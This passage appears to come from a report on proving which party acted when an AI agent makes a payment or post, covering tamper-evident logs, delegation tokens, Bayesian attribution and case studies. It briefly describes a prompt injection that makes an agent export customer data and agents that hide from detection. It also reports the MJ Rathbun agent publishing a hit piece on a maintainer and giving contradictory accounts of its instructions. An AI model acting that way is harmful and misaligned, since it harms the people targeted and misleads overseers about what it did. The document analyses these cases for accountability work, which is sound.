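| 3 | $60 | 3 × 95 + 60 = 345, so 45 | 3 × 65 + 60 = 255, so 55 |

A verifier who recomputes the chain gets 65 for the second link where the log has 95, and knows where the trouble starts. The host can write in 65, but then the third link is wrong. Once the host has corrected that as well, the log is consistent again, and only somebody who knows that the final link used to be 45 can tell. (The toy hash is much too weak for real use, since changing $945 to $845 would leave every link as it was. Nobody knows how to find such a substitute for SHA-256.)

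Systems therefore sign the final link in the log's chain. This works only if the host doesn't have the signing key. A host that has it can sign the forged chain's final link, 55, and the result looks exactly like an honest log of a day on which the agent paid $915. In InterSAGE, the design by Zou and colleagues, a host that controls the kernel can rebuild the whole chain and have the kernel sign it again.

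A chain by itself also doesn't reveal entries missing from the end. If the host deletes the last of three payments, the remaining two still form a valid log.

### Outside signatures, checkpoints and witnesses

One remedy is to have an independent service hold the signing key. The host sends the latest hash in its log's chain to the service, which signs it and keeps a dated list of what it has signed. After that, the host needs the service's help to change an earlier entry undetected. The host can still rewrite entries before they are covered by a signature, so if the service signs once a day, the host has up to a day to do so.

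Publishing checkpoints has a similar effect and requires no special service. A checkpoint is the latest link and the number of entries so far, and the operator could send one to the bank every hour. Because a real link is a hash, it reveals practically nothing about the payments. A bank that has "3 entries, 45" on file will notice if the log later has two entries or ends in 55. In *Agent Identity Framework*, a proposal posted with the IETF, Sharif (2026) argues that a log needs both chaining and this kind of outside anchoring, because when an agent keeps its own log, the operator can modify the agent to record whatever suits the operator.

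With a plain hash chain, a reader must go through the whole log to check one entry. Transparency logs avoid this with a Merkle tree. The software hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. Proving that an entry is in the tree takes one additional hash per level, or three for a log of eight entries and 20 for a log of a million. Another short proof shows that today's tree contains yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which lists the certificates issued to websites so that site owners can spot any obtained without their permission. *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes Merkle trees for the history of agents' identities and actions, so that an agent further down a chain can check that history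 before relying on a request.

A host can still keep two trees. It might show the bank a root for the version with $945 and the company a root for the version with $915. Each version passes every check, so neither the bank nor the company has reason to suspect anything until they compare roots.

Witnesses make the comparison routine. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last root it saw and countersigns a new one only after checking that the new tree extends the old one. If readers require signatures from k of n witnesses, any two groups of k share at least 2k − n members. With five witnesses and four required signatures, the host could get two conflicting histories accepted only if at least three witnesses signed both, which no honest witness would do. This assumes the witnesses are independent, and if the operator runs three of the five, the witnesses add very little protection.

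Witnesses don't read the entries, so they protect a false entry just as they protect a true one. Sharif's draft is unclear on this point. It distinguishes attestation, a claim only as trustworthy as the party making it, from evidence, which anyone can check without trusting whoever produced it. It then counts a signed and chained hash of a request and its response as evidence. The hash shows that the request and response haven't changed since somebody recorded them, but it doesn't show that the agent sent the request, which remains the logger's claim.

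### Records kept by the recipient

The bank keeps its own record of every payment order it receives, and the host cannot edit that record. If the bank has an order that the host's log lacks, the log is incomplete or somebody used the agent's key without going through the logging software. If the log has an order that the bank never received, the entry may be false or the order may have been lost in transit.

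The comparison is more useful if the bank returns a signed receipt containing a hash of the order and the bank's own date. The agent's software adds this receipt to the log. The bank then can't credibly deny receiving the order, and the host can't change the order's date. A Web Proof can serve a similar purpose when the service doesn't sign its replies.

The recipient sees only what reaches it, though. An agent that refuses a payment sends the bank nothing, so the bank's records can't show forty-nine refusals. The model vendor's logs might show them, but somebody would have to match those logs with the bank's records, as in the Hugging Face case.

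Recipients may also have their own interests. A bank that sent money to the wrong account would prefer a record in which the agent gave that account number. Many recipients also can't tell who contacted them. Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. In April 2026, 99.4% had no cryptographic identity check, no signed messages and no protection against replayed messages. A log on such a server can show that a request arrived, but it is weak evidence of who sent it.

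### Agent non-repudiation and K-Veritas

Keita and Homan give the most exact definition so far of what an agent's log should guarantee. It starts with a *designation* D, a rule that picks out which actions somebody must account for, such as tool calls, file writes, messages and the creation of sub-agents. A system provides agent non-repudiation with respect to D if, for every action xₖ with D(xₖ) = 1, the record contains an entry that ties together

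- αₖ, the identity of the agent that performed the action;
- (ιₖ, ωₖ), the inputs and outputs observed at the time;
- the action's position in the session.

If anyone, including the operator, denies or alters an entry in the record after the session, a verifier must reject the record and identify the altered entry.

How much the record shows depends on what D covers. If D covers only tool calls, even a perfect record can omit a run in which the agent considered a payment and decided against it, because that run may not have called any tool.

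Keita and Homan add a requirement of completeness, since a system could protect its entries perfectly and still fail to write some of them. The software must have no path by which a designated action can take effect before its entry is in the record. They don't accept an instruction telling the agent to log what it does, because a bug or a dishonest operator could skip the entry. Their own system, K-Veritas, places a recording hook at the point where the agent hands a request to a tool. For the invoice agent it would work like this:

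1. An outside server signs an opening record that contains D, the identity of the session and the start time. The hash of this record is the first link.
2. The agent requests a payment. The hook adds an entry to the chain and only then lets the request through.
3. When the session closes, the server signs the final link.
4. A verifier recomputes the chain, checks both signatures and reports the first entry that doesn't fit.

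Since the entry comes before the payment, it can't show that the payment succeeded. The bank's confirmation presumably needs an entry of its own.

The design also handles agents that create other agents. Each entry names the agent that acted and the top-level agent it belongs to, and the creation of a sub-agent is also logged as an entry. A verifier can therefore work out from the record which agent created which, and an operator who later alters an entry to blame a different sub-agent for a payment will break the chain.

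K-Veritas keeps the signing key on a separate attestation service, away from the party whose actions are logged. Keita and Homan think an independent non-profit should run this service. It receives only hashes, which protects the operator's confidential data but also means the service can't distinguish a true log from an invented one.

In Keita and Homan's description of the agent version, the server signs at the beginning and end of a session. In between, the chain is on the logged party's machine, where a host could rebuild it. The definition allows this because it guarantees protection only after the session. If an agent runs for months, the operator would have to close and reopen sessions often, or publish checkpoints.

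K-Veritas began as a tool for scientific experiments, and its formal guarantee concerns the reports it produces for them. If R is the observer's record of what it witnessed, and R\* is any record that an attacker presents with a signature σ\*, then

Pr[Verify(R\*, σ\*) = 1 and R\* ≠ R] ≤ ε_sig + ε_hash

The two terms on the right are the chances of forging a signature and of finding two inputs with the same hash, and both are practically zero. So an attacker can't pass off a different record as the observer's. But R contains only what the observer saw, and the guarantee applies to a limited class of attackers. Keita and Homan admit that a compromised operating system, malicious firmware or a deceptive virtual machine can feed the observer false information, and that software alone can't prevent this.

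Keita and Homan argue that K-Veritas at least makes cheating harder, because a dishonest researcher who could otherwise cheat with a text editor would have to run real computation or compromise the core of an operating system. This is a fair defense for experiments, but it is much less reassuring for a hosted agent, because the host already controls the layer that an attacker would need to compromise. K-Veritas therefore provides good evidence that an operator didn't edit a log afterwards, but weak evidence that whoever administers the machine didn't forge it. Keita and Homan plan to add hardware-backed attestation, which would strengthen the evidence against forgery by the host to the extent that the chip can be trusted.

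The system partly addresses cherry-picking. In experiments, it registers every run with the service when the run ends, including runs that failed or were interrupted. The final report states how many runs there were and how many the author kept. A bank that saw "50 runs, 1 kept" next to an approval would have reason to suspect that the host had rerun the agent until it approved. Runs outside the observer don't appear, so a host could still rehearse with a private copy of the agent. But if the bank accepted only recorded runs, the host would still need the agent to approve during one of them, and a refusal would count against the host.

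K-Veritas is in use, with 43 public records as of October 2026, but the examples that Keita and Homan describe in detail are all computing experiments. It is still unknown how well the agent version resists a hostile operator.

### Tokens that name both the person and the agent

Many agents act under a person's name, so even an unaltered log can be misleading. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) gives the example of an agent that uses an employee's access token. After reading a web page with planted instructions, the agent exports a customer list at two in the morning. The service logs this as a legitimate export by the employee, so the entry names the wrong actor. Enterprise Security Tech reports that guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners describes a similar risk, in which compromised agents approve payments or change contracts and still look legitimate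 in audit logs.

Since January 2020, RFC 8693, an extension of OAuth, has provided a standard way to name both the employee and the agent in one token. The agent's software presents the employee's token and its own credential to the login server, which issues a new token with two fields: `sub` for the employee who delegated the task and `act` for the agent that is acting. The service can then log both. If the agent passes the task to a second agent, the new token can list the first one inside the `act` field. Under the standard, however, earlier actors are listed only for information, and services are not to base access decisions on them. For this reason, Darinor describes the delegation chain as something nobody enforces yet.

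The two fields show which credentials somebody presented to the login server. A host that has the agent's credential and the employee's token can obtain the same combined token and act under both names. A finance manager with access to the agent's credential could also make a payment that the log attributes to the agent, whereas the old log would have recorded only a human name.

Surapani and colleagues describe HDP, a protocol that adds signatures to the chain. It records the human's authorization at the start of a session, and each agent that passes the task on adds a signed entry. Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session identifier can check the chain later, even offline. The signatures provide key-holder non-repudiation for each step, but they don't establish whether the human intended the payment at the end.

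An entry could also record which model was running. Nguyen and Husain (2026) do this for agents from different organisations in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*. Before an agent runs, their software compares its model, its tools and a hash of its instructions with the approved versions. The software then writes every allowed action to a signed hash chain, along with the agent's identity and model. In their tests, the system with these checks stopped 100% of model substitutions, up from 0%, and 100% of altered instructions, up from 27%.

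These results come from a simulation that ran the checks in the same process as everything else. Nguyen and Husain don't measure the host, and they explain that signing the checks would have added nothing because no separate, untrusted party produced them. A real deployment would have such a party. A host that altered the checking software could run any model and record the approved one in the log. The simulation also checks a request only where it first enters the group of organisations. Agents that handle the request later aren't checked again, so the model logged for them is only assumed.

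### Agent labels in a cloud log

Cloud providers have begun to identify agents in their logs too. Amazon Web Services (AWS) records activity in customers' accounts through a service called CloudTrail. In late 2026, AWS extended a feature called trusted identity propagation, which carries details about the user from a company's login system into those records. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026), published on 1 December, shows how to use the feature to distinguish an engineer's own activity from that of a coding agent on the same laptop.

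Coding agents usually identify themselves through environment variables, short pieces of text that they pass to other programs they start. These may include the agent's name and a session number. Steele's tool reads the variables and sends the details to a login server, which puts them in a signed token. AWS then copies them into CloudTrail. In Steele's example, the log entry shows that Amp made the request on behalf of "aidan", and it includes the session and the laptop's serial number. If an agent deletes a storage bucket, an administrator can use the entry to find the conversation in which the agent decided to delete it.

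An agent could lie to an ordinary tool of this kind. Steele's tool uses App Attest, a macOS 27 feature that lets a server check that a message came from an untampered copy of a particular app. The tool also keeps its key in the Mac's Secure Enclave, where other programs can't use it. So the login server has good evidence that the genuine tool read the label.

The evidence that the label was right is much weaker. App Attest covers the tool but not the environment variables, which the tool accepts without checking. Steele calls the detection "best-effort" and notes that a malicious agent could hide its presence. An engineer could presumably also set the variables by hand and have the log attribute their own work to an agent. The log entry does record the type of evidence, in a field that contains "env" in the example. Steele intends the tool for everyday operations, not for locking anything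 down, and he hasn't closely reviewed the code, which an AI wrote.

An investigator should also ask where the agent was running. If it ran on an engineer's laptop, AWS received the agent's requests and recorded them in CloudTrail, which the engineer can't edit. If it ran on AWS's servers, AWS is both the host and the recipient. CloudTrail can produce hourly digests of its log files, each linked to the previous one and signed by AWS. These protect the log from the customer's administrators, but not from AWS, which holds the signing key.

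### Standards and legal duties

The US standards body NIST has so far asked questions about agents' logs but has not set requirements. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) invited comments on a planned project, including how to make agents log their actions and intent in a "tamper-proof and verifiable manner" and how to tie those actions back to a human's authorization. The project covers agents inside a company that controls both the agents and the systems they use. It leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for later, although a verifier has the least reason to believe the host in those cases.

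NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post that draws on the comments, is firmer about identity. It says that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the person or system that operates them, and that sharing a person's credentials with an agent leaves gaps in accountability. Running an agent under a user's local account undermines non-repudiation for the same reason. The post also warns against relying on human approval to fill the gap. People who face constant requests learn to click "allow" without reading, so a log full of their approvals is very little evidence of what they intended.

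The IETF is at an earlier stage. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the problem came up in several groups at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. One was a new session called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability, or AUDIT, which was a preliminary discussion and not a working group meeting, according to the agenda. The organisers allowed no presentations of draft solutions and gave the longest slot to debating what a future group should cover. The agenda separates logging from auditing and lists privacy as a concern. That concern is reasonable, since a log detailed enough to settle a dispute about an agent will also contain a good deal about the person the agent works for.

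Several proposals on agents' permissions are further along. Flanagan (2026) reviews them in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* and finds two independent ones named AAuth. One is by Dick Hardt, who co-wrote the bearer token standard, and the other, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth. A third proposal, the AI Identity Management System, belongs to an existing IETF working group on software identity. A service that needs to log agents consistently can't yet know which of these its customers will use.

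Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Other articles require providers and deployers to keep any logs under their control for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. An agent that only pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

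Sharif objects that current logs don't separate what an agent did from what its user did, which undermines the audits that regulators rely on. Article 12 also doesn't require a hash chain, an outside signature or a copy held by anyone else. A company could comply with a log it can rewrite, and would produce that log itself in a dispute about its own agent.

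## Deciding who acted when several parties could have signed

A log that its owner could have rewritten is weak evidence but still has some value, as does an attestation report from a server that a suspect owns. An investigator who accepted only unforgeable evidence would leave most disputes about agents undecided. Investigators can instead list everyone who could have acted and compare how well each possible explanation fits the evidence.

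### A disputed payment in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, is easiest to use here in terms of odds. For two suspects, A and B, and a piece of evidence E:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

P(A) is the probability that A acted, before anyone looked at E. P(E | A) is the probability of finding E if A acted. The last fraction is called the likelihood ratio. If E is equally likely whoever acted, the ratio is 1 and E should not change anyone's estimate of who acted. With more than two suspects, the investigator gives each one an initial weight, multiplies it by the probability of the evidence if that suspect acted, and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

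Suppose a company's purchasing agent runs in a TEE on a rented server, and an order validly signed with the agent's key pays $18,000 to an unfamiliar supplier. The company blames the agent and claims on an insurance policy that covers the agent's mistakes but not payments by the company's own staff. The insurer considers four explanations: the agent made the payment (perhaps because somebody deceived it), or someone at the company, someone at the host, or an intruder used the key without going through the agent. The numbers in the table are invented. Each cell gives the probability of the evidence if that party acted, followed by the party's updated share of the total probability.

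| Evidence | Agent | Operator | Host | Intruder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| The signature is valid | 1, still 60% | 1, still 25% | 1, still 5% | 1, still 10% |
| The key has a valid attestation report | 0.9, now 89% | 0.1, now 4% | 0.5, now 4% | 0.2, now 3% |
| The bank's record shows that the order came from the company's office network | 0.01, now 24% | 0.6, now 66% | 0.01, now 1% | 0.1, now 9% |
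| The agent's log has no entry for the order | 0.05, now 2% | 0.9, now 87% | 0.5, now 1% | 0.8, now 10% |

The signature rules out people who had no access to the key, but it doesn't help determine which of the remaining four acted, because any of them could have produced it.

The attestation report is strong evidence that the operator wasn't involved, since the operator would have had to bypass the TEE to sign. It is weaker evidence that the host wasn't involved, because the host has possession of the machine and might have forged the report.

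But the bank recorded the order as coming from the company's office, and the agent, which runs in a data center, has no ordinary way to send one from there. This makes it more likely that someone at the company sent the order. The bank's record is also credible because the bank has no stake in whether the insurer pays, and nobody at the company can edit the bank's records.

The missing log entry also counts against the agent's involvement, but the logging could have failed or someone could have deleted the entry later, so the agent's figure is 0.05 and not zero.

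The insurer now has a reason to doubt the attestation report, or at least what people inferred from it. It might check whether the measured program left administrators a way in, like the timed release of tee_hee_he's passwords.

The result depends a good deal on the starting weights. If the operator's were 5 instead of 25, with the others unchanged, the operator would finish at 58% and the intruder at 34%. Nobody has good statistics on how often each party is responsible in disputes about agents, so an honest investigator would try several sets of starting weights and report the range of results.

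### Evidence from the same machine

Multiplying the figures this way assumes that each piece of evidence is as informative with the others as it would be without them. Evidence from a single host often violates this assumption.

Suppose the host is a suspect and produces three records from its server: the agent's log, a list of running programs and a record of network traffic. All three indicate that the agent made the payment. Taken alone, each is ten times likelier if the agent acted than if the host did. Multiplying gives 1,000 to 1, so a verifier who began with even odds would be 99.9% sure that the agent acted. But a host that had falsified the log would hardly leave the other two records to contradict it. The correct calculation for the host is

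P(E₁, E₂, E₃ | host) = P(E₁ | host) × P(E₂ | E₁, host) × P(E₃ | E₁, E₂, host)

If the first record is false, the second and third are almost certain to match it, so the last two factors are close to 1. The three records together then give odds of about 10 to 1, or 91%, the same as the log alone.

This problem slightly affects the table above, because a host that forged the attestation report would probably have added a false log entry too. Lowering the host's last figure from 0.5 to 0.1 makes practically no difference, since the host was already down to 1%. The change would matter in a dispute where the host was the main suspect.

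It helps to ask who could have falsified each piece of evidence. Another record from the same server adds little, but one from the bank, the model vendor or an independent notary can add a lot.

### The Post Office's missing suspects

A calculation can identify the party who acted only if that party is on the list of suspects. British courts convicted hundreds of people partly because the list of suspects was too short.

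Since 2000, Post Office branches have kept their accounts in Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu operates. If Horizon showed more cash than a branch had, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. According to Mayer Brown (2025), more than 900 subpostmasters were reportedly convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015. There had been 90 convictions in the previous 11 years.

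The Post Office attributed the shortfalls to carelessness or crime in the branches. Mr Justice Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, found that the software could also have produced them, and that somebody at Fujitsu could have changed the accounts.

Fujitsu could insert transactions into branch accounts. Until 2012, everyone in its support center had database permissions that a Fujitsu engineer described in 2011 as "extremely powerful". The original design was meant to give staff these permissions only temporarily, for emergencies. The expert witnesses agreed that anyone with these permissions could do whatever they wanted in the system. Fujitsu had not told the Post Office about the problem.

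None of this shows that Fujitsu's staff caused any particular shortfall, and the evidence of bugs was stronger. Fraser accepted that 22 different bugs had lasting effects on branch accounts. In one 2017 case, a subpostmaster took £100 from a customer for a top-up. The first attempt timed out and the second worked, but Horizon charged the branch £200. Fujitsu suggested in an internal note that this might be a "user error". Fraser found no basis for that, because the detailed log clearly showed the failed attempt.

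The rise in convictions, from about eight a year to more than fifty, was itself a clue. Better detection of theft could explain some of the increase, but probably not all of it. The Post Office treated the failures as "individual instances of individual problems", but Fraser thought it should have noticed a pattern by then.

An operator accused on the basis of its host's records is in a similar position to the subpostmasters in the Post Office Horizon cases. The host can change the records and also has most of the information that would reveal a fault.

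English criminal law made the subpostmasters' position worse. Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* describes the repeal of a rule that, until 2000, required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer was working properly. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence otherwise. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports that the Post Office had argued for this change and then prosecuted subpostmasters under it. The accused could blame the software but had no way to show it was faulty, and the Post Office did not disclose what it knew.

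In the odds calculation, the presumption sets the starting weight of a software fault near zero, and only the defendant has a reason to raise it. The Expert Witness Institute explains that a defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty. The burden then shifts to whoever relies on the evidence. The rule is reasonable if both sides can inspect the system, but a subpostmaster could not inspect Horizon.

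The presumption was still in force when the UK government sought views on changing it in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence that closed in April 2025. It attributed the miscarriages of justice to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which suggests that changing the presumption would not be enough without better disclosure. It also wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, but not evidence that a device merely records. An agent's log could be hard to classify, because an entry such as "payment approved" may be a recording of what the model wrote or the orchestration code's own account of what happened.

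### A stolen key at Microsoft

Investigators acting in good faith can also overlook a suspect. In 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge access tokens for customers' email accounts. The US State Department noticed unusual mailbox access in its logs and alerted Microsoft in June. Microsoft's investigators first assumed that the group had stolen genuine tokens, probably with malware on the customers' own devices, and only later worked out that the tokens were forged.

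The two explanations put the break-in at different companies, but a successful login was almost no help in choosing between them because Microsoft's email service accepted the forged tokens as valid. The first warning came from a record of how someone used the tokens.

Microsoft's service produced that record. It was good evidence against an outside group that hadn't altered it, but it would have been much weaker in a dispute over whether Microsoft's staff had read the mail.

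### Developers accused of posing as their agents

How strongly an investigator should initially suspect the operator depends partly on how often operators impersonate their agents. Grigor and colleagues mention impersonation for gain, as well as developers who allegedly manipulated an agent's outputs to advertise tokens or authorize salary payments.

The support for this is thin, consisting of three posts on X from 2024. According to the paper's reference list, the first presents evidence that a developer impersonated an AI in the logging system of an agent called raiba ai, the second discusses how attackers and biased owners might manipulate agents, and the third concerns a grant to Truth Terminal. Only the first is plainly about impersonation, and it is an accusation on social media.

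These posts show that people suspect developers of impersonation and that developers sometimes have a motive. They don't show how common impersonation is, and the possibility that many cases go unnoticed is no reason to assume a high rate.

### MJ Rathbun

A better documented dispute began in February 2026, when crabby-rathbun, the GitHub account of an agent called MJ Rathbun, proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it. As Willison (2026) recounts, the account replied with a link to a blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice. Nobody knew who ran the agent, or whether that person had ordered the attack.

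In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a post on his blog The Shamblog, Shambaugh used public GitHub data to show that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. He considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time.

The operator then came forward anonymously, in mid-February according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, and called the project a "social experiment". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before the agent published it. (The published statement contains the clause "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the context suggests that a "not" is missing.)

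In a follow-up post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without instructions to attack, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person posing as an AI wrote it. Most of the evidence he lists distinguishes the last explanation from the other two. The ratings in this table are rough judgments about that evidence.

| Evidence | Was it an agent or a person? | Did the agent act alone or on orders? |
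|---|---|---|
| 59 hours of activity, day and night | Strong evidence of an agent | Almost no help |
| Research and long posts, produced faster than a person could write them | Strong evidence of an agent | Almost no help |
| Plain apostrophes in the agent's posts, curly ones in the operator's statement | Some evidence of an agent | No help |
| An apology and no further attacks | Little help | Some evidence against a deliberate prank |
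| The operator's denial | Little help | Little help |

An agent told once to retaliate could have worked through the same 59 hours at the same speed. Shambaugh acknowledged in his first analysis that the timing did not show whether the operator had directed the attack.

The operator published the agent's "soul" document, a file of instructions that told it to have strong opinions and not to back down. The same text, minus a few lines at the end, appeared on the agent's blog. Shambaugh counts the match in favor of the operator's account. But the operator had already shown that they could upload posts to that blog, so the two copies may not be independent evidence. Shambaugh acknowledges elsewhere in his post that the operator may have made up the whole document.

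The agent's own account is no more reliable. In one comment, it wrote both that its operator had given it guidance only after the incident and that it had deployed itself and given itself that guidance.

The prompts that the operator's software sent to the model vendors would help most, because an instruction to attack Shambaugh would normally appear there. By his odds, autonomous action is 3.75 times as likely as direction by the operator. Suppose a directed attack would leave an instruction in the vendors' logs nine times out of ten (an invented figure). If complete logs contained no such instruction, the odds for autonomous action would rise to 37.5 to 1. But the operator had switched between models from several providers, so no single company had the full record, and Shambaugh had no logs beyond the agent's activity on GitHub.

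### What timing can show

*The Moltbook Illusion* tried to separate autonomous accounts from human-driven ones by timing alone. Its measure is the coefficient of variation,

CoV = σ / μ

where μ is the average gap between an account's posts and σ is the standard deviation of those gaps. OpenClaw agents wake up on a schedule, so the study expects an agent left to itself to post at regular intervals and a human's interventions to make the intervals irregular. It classifies accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were in the first group and 54.8% in the second.

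An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. But a script that publishes four posts one second apart, waits four hours and repeats the cycle scores about 1.7. The study would classify the script's account as human-influenced, even though no human is involved after the script starts.

Moltbook had many accounts with bursts like this. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, examined the 100 most active accounts still running near the end of their study. They rated the timing of 99 as irregular, although the accounts were clearly automated. The busiest made 58,995 posts and comments, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Irregular timing is poor evidence that a person was operating the account, though the two studies don't directly contradict each other, because *The Moltbook Illusion* measured only posts.

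The main validation of the timing method is also doubtful. The token reset after the database leak came with a shutdown of about 44 hours. *The Moltbook Illusion* reports that irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours after the restart, and concludes that human-operated accounts returned first. Elsewhere it reports that the share of autonomous accounts jumped to 47.9% after the restart, and attributes this to scheduled agents resuming before humans did. It treats both findings as support for the method. If either order of return would have supported the method, the order has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and is not evidence for it. The study also had no accounts whose true status was known, and its timing groups were not significantly related to the content of posts or the profiles of the agents' owners.

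In this study, 54% of the classified Moltbook accounts were "human-influenced," a category that includes accounts whose owners occasionally prompt a real agent. Shambaugh incorrectly cites the study as estimating that 54% of Moltbook activity came from humans masquerading as bots.

Very fast activity is better evidence, but it shows only that a person probably didn't type the messages. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes a Moltbook agent, eudaemon_0, that wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days, nearly half of them less than five seconds after the previous one. Moltbook still suspended the account for a while because it failed a test meant to confirm that it was an AI.

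Speed shows that software posted the comments, but it doesn't show that a model decided what to post. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), which applies the timing measure to online markets, sensibly treats regular timing only as "automation-consistent behavior". *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), a study of more than two million Moltbook posts, says its data can't show whether a given agent was autonomous, human-directed or human-operated.

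### Blaming the agent

People can also blame an agent for something they did themselves. This takes no technical skill if the agent and its operator share a key, because the operator can make a payment and then say the agent made it.

A bare denial is very weak evidence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 95% of operators who did nothing wrong would deny involvement, and so would 90% of those who acted. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. Details help more if the operator couldn't easily have made them up and somebody else can check them, such as a model vendor's record of the prompt that led to the payment.

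Proof that someone owns an agent can work against them. Before MJ Rathbun's operator came forward, Shambaugh asked anyone claiming the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This is a sound way to expose impostors, but anyone who passes the test has also proved that they can post as the agent.

The same excuse is available when online services give agents their own access keys. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) studied a marketplace where agents can pay people to do tasks, and notes that a person can use an agent's key directly. It therefore looked for three signs of automation: bursts of posts, reused templates, and web addresses to which the marketplace sends automatic replies. The busiest account posted 20 tasks, half of them within 28 seconds of the previous one. The five most active accounts each showed at least two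 of the signs.

The study treats these three signs as independent, which is fair if the alternative is a person filling in a form by hand. They are not independent if that person wrote a short script, because one script would produce all three. Someone who wanted to blame an agent could use such a script.

Whether an operator gains by lying about who made a payment depends on the rules. If it is equally liable for payments made by its agent and by its employees, it gains nothing by blaming the agent. The insurance policy in the invented example creates a motive to lie because it covers one kind of payment and not the other.

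### Responsibility without attribution

A court can often decide who must pay without deciding who acted. In the invented example, the leading explanation changes from the agent to the operator as the evidence comes in, but the probability that it was one of the two stays between 85% and 93% throughout. If the supplier had delivered the goods and sued for payment, a rule making the company answerable for both its agent and its staff would have settled the case at almost any stage, because civil courts normally require only that a claim be more likely true than not.

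A contract can go further and, like the rule in *How to Count AIs*, make the company responsible for every order signed with its key. This gives companies a good reason to protect their keys, but it also makes them pay when the host or an intruder was at fault, unless they can recover the money.

A company that wants to recover its money from the host must show that the host, and not the company's own finance manager, used the key. The insurer also has to know who acted, because its policy treats the possible culprits differently. In general, a liability rule can replace attribution only if it puts all the likely suspects on the same side of the case.

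The EU AI Act divides duties among the companies that supply the model, those that supply the system and those that deploy it. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that this division works best if each party's role is clear and the system changes little after release, and that agents strain both assumptions. The parties also know different things about the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues call the result a problem of "many hands", in which responsibility is so fragmented that requiring providers to disclose information does not fix it.

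When the evidence is evenly balanced, the party with the burden of proof loses. Putting that burden on whoever controls the records would give hosts and operators a reason to keep logs that outsiders can check, and it would have helped the subpostmasters. But an honest host would sometimes have to pay for a loss it didn't cause because a disk failure had destroyed its logs.

Criminal law is the hardest case, because a prosecutor has to identify a person and prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The 87% in the example is the probability that *someone* at the company used the key. If three employees had access and nothing distinguishes them, the probability for each is 29%, which would not justify convicting anyone. Making the company pay for the order would still be reasonable.

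Under each of Shambaugh's three explanations of the MJ Rathbun case, a human wrote the attack, approved it, or ran the agent that published it and left it running for six more days. A court might be able to hold that person liable without deciding which explanation is correct, although damages could depend on intent. But the operator remained anonymous. Shambaugh found clues to the person's location and background but decided not to publish them because he didn't want to start a witch hunt.
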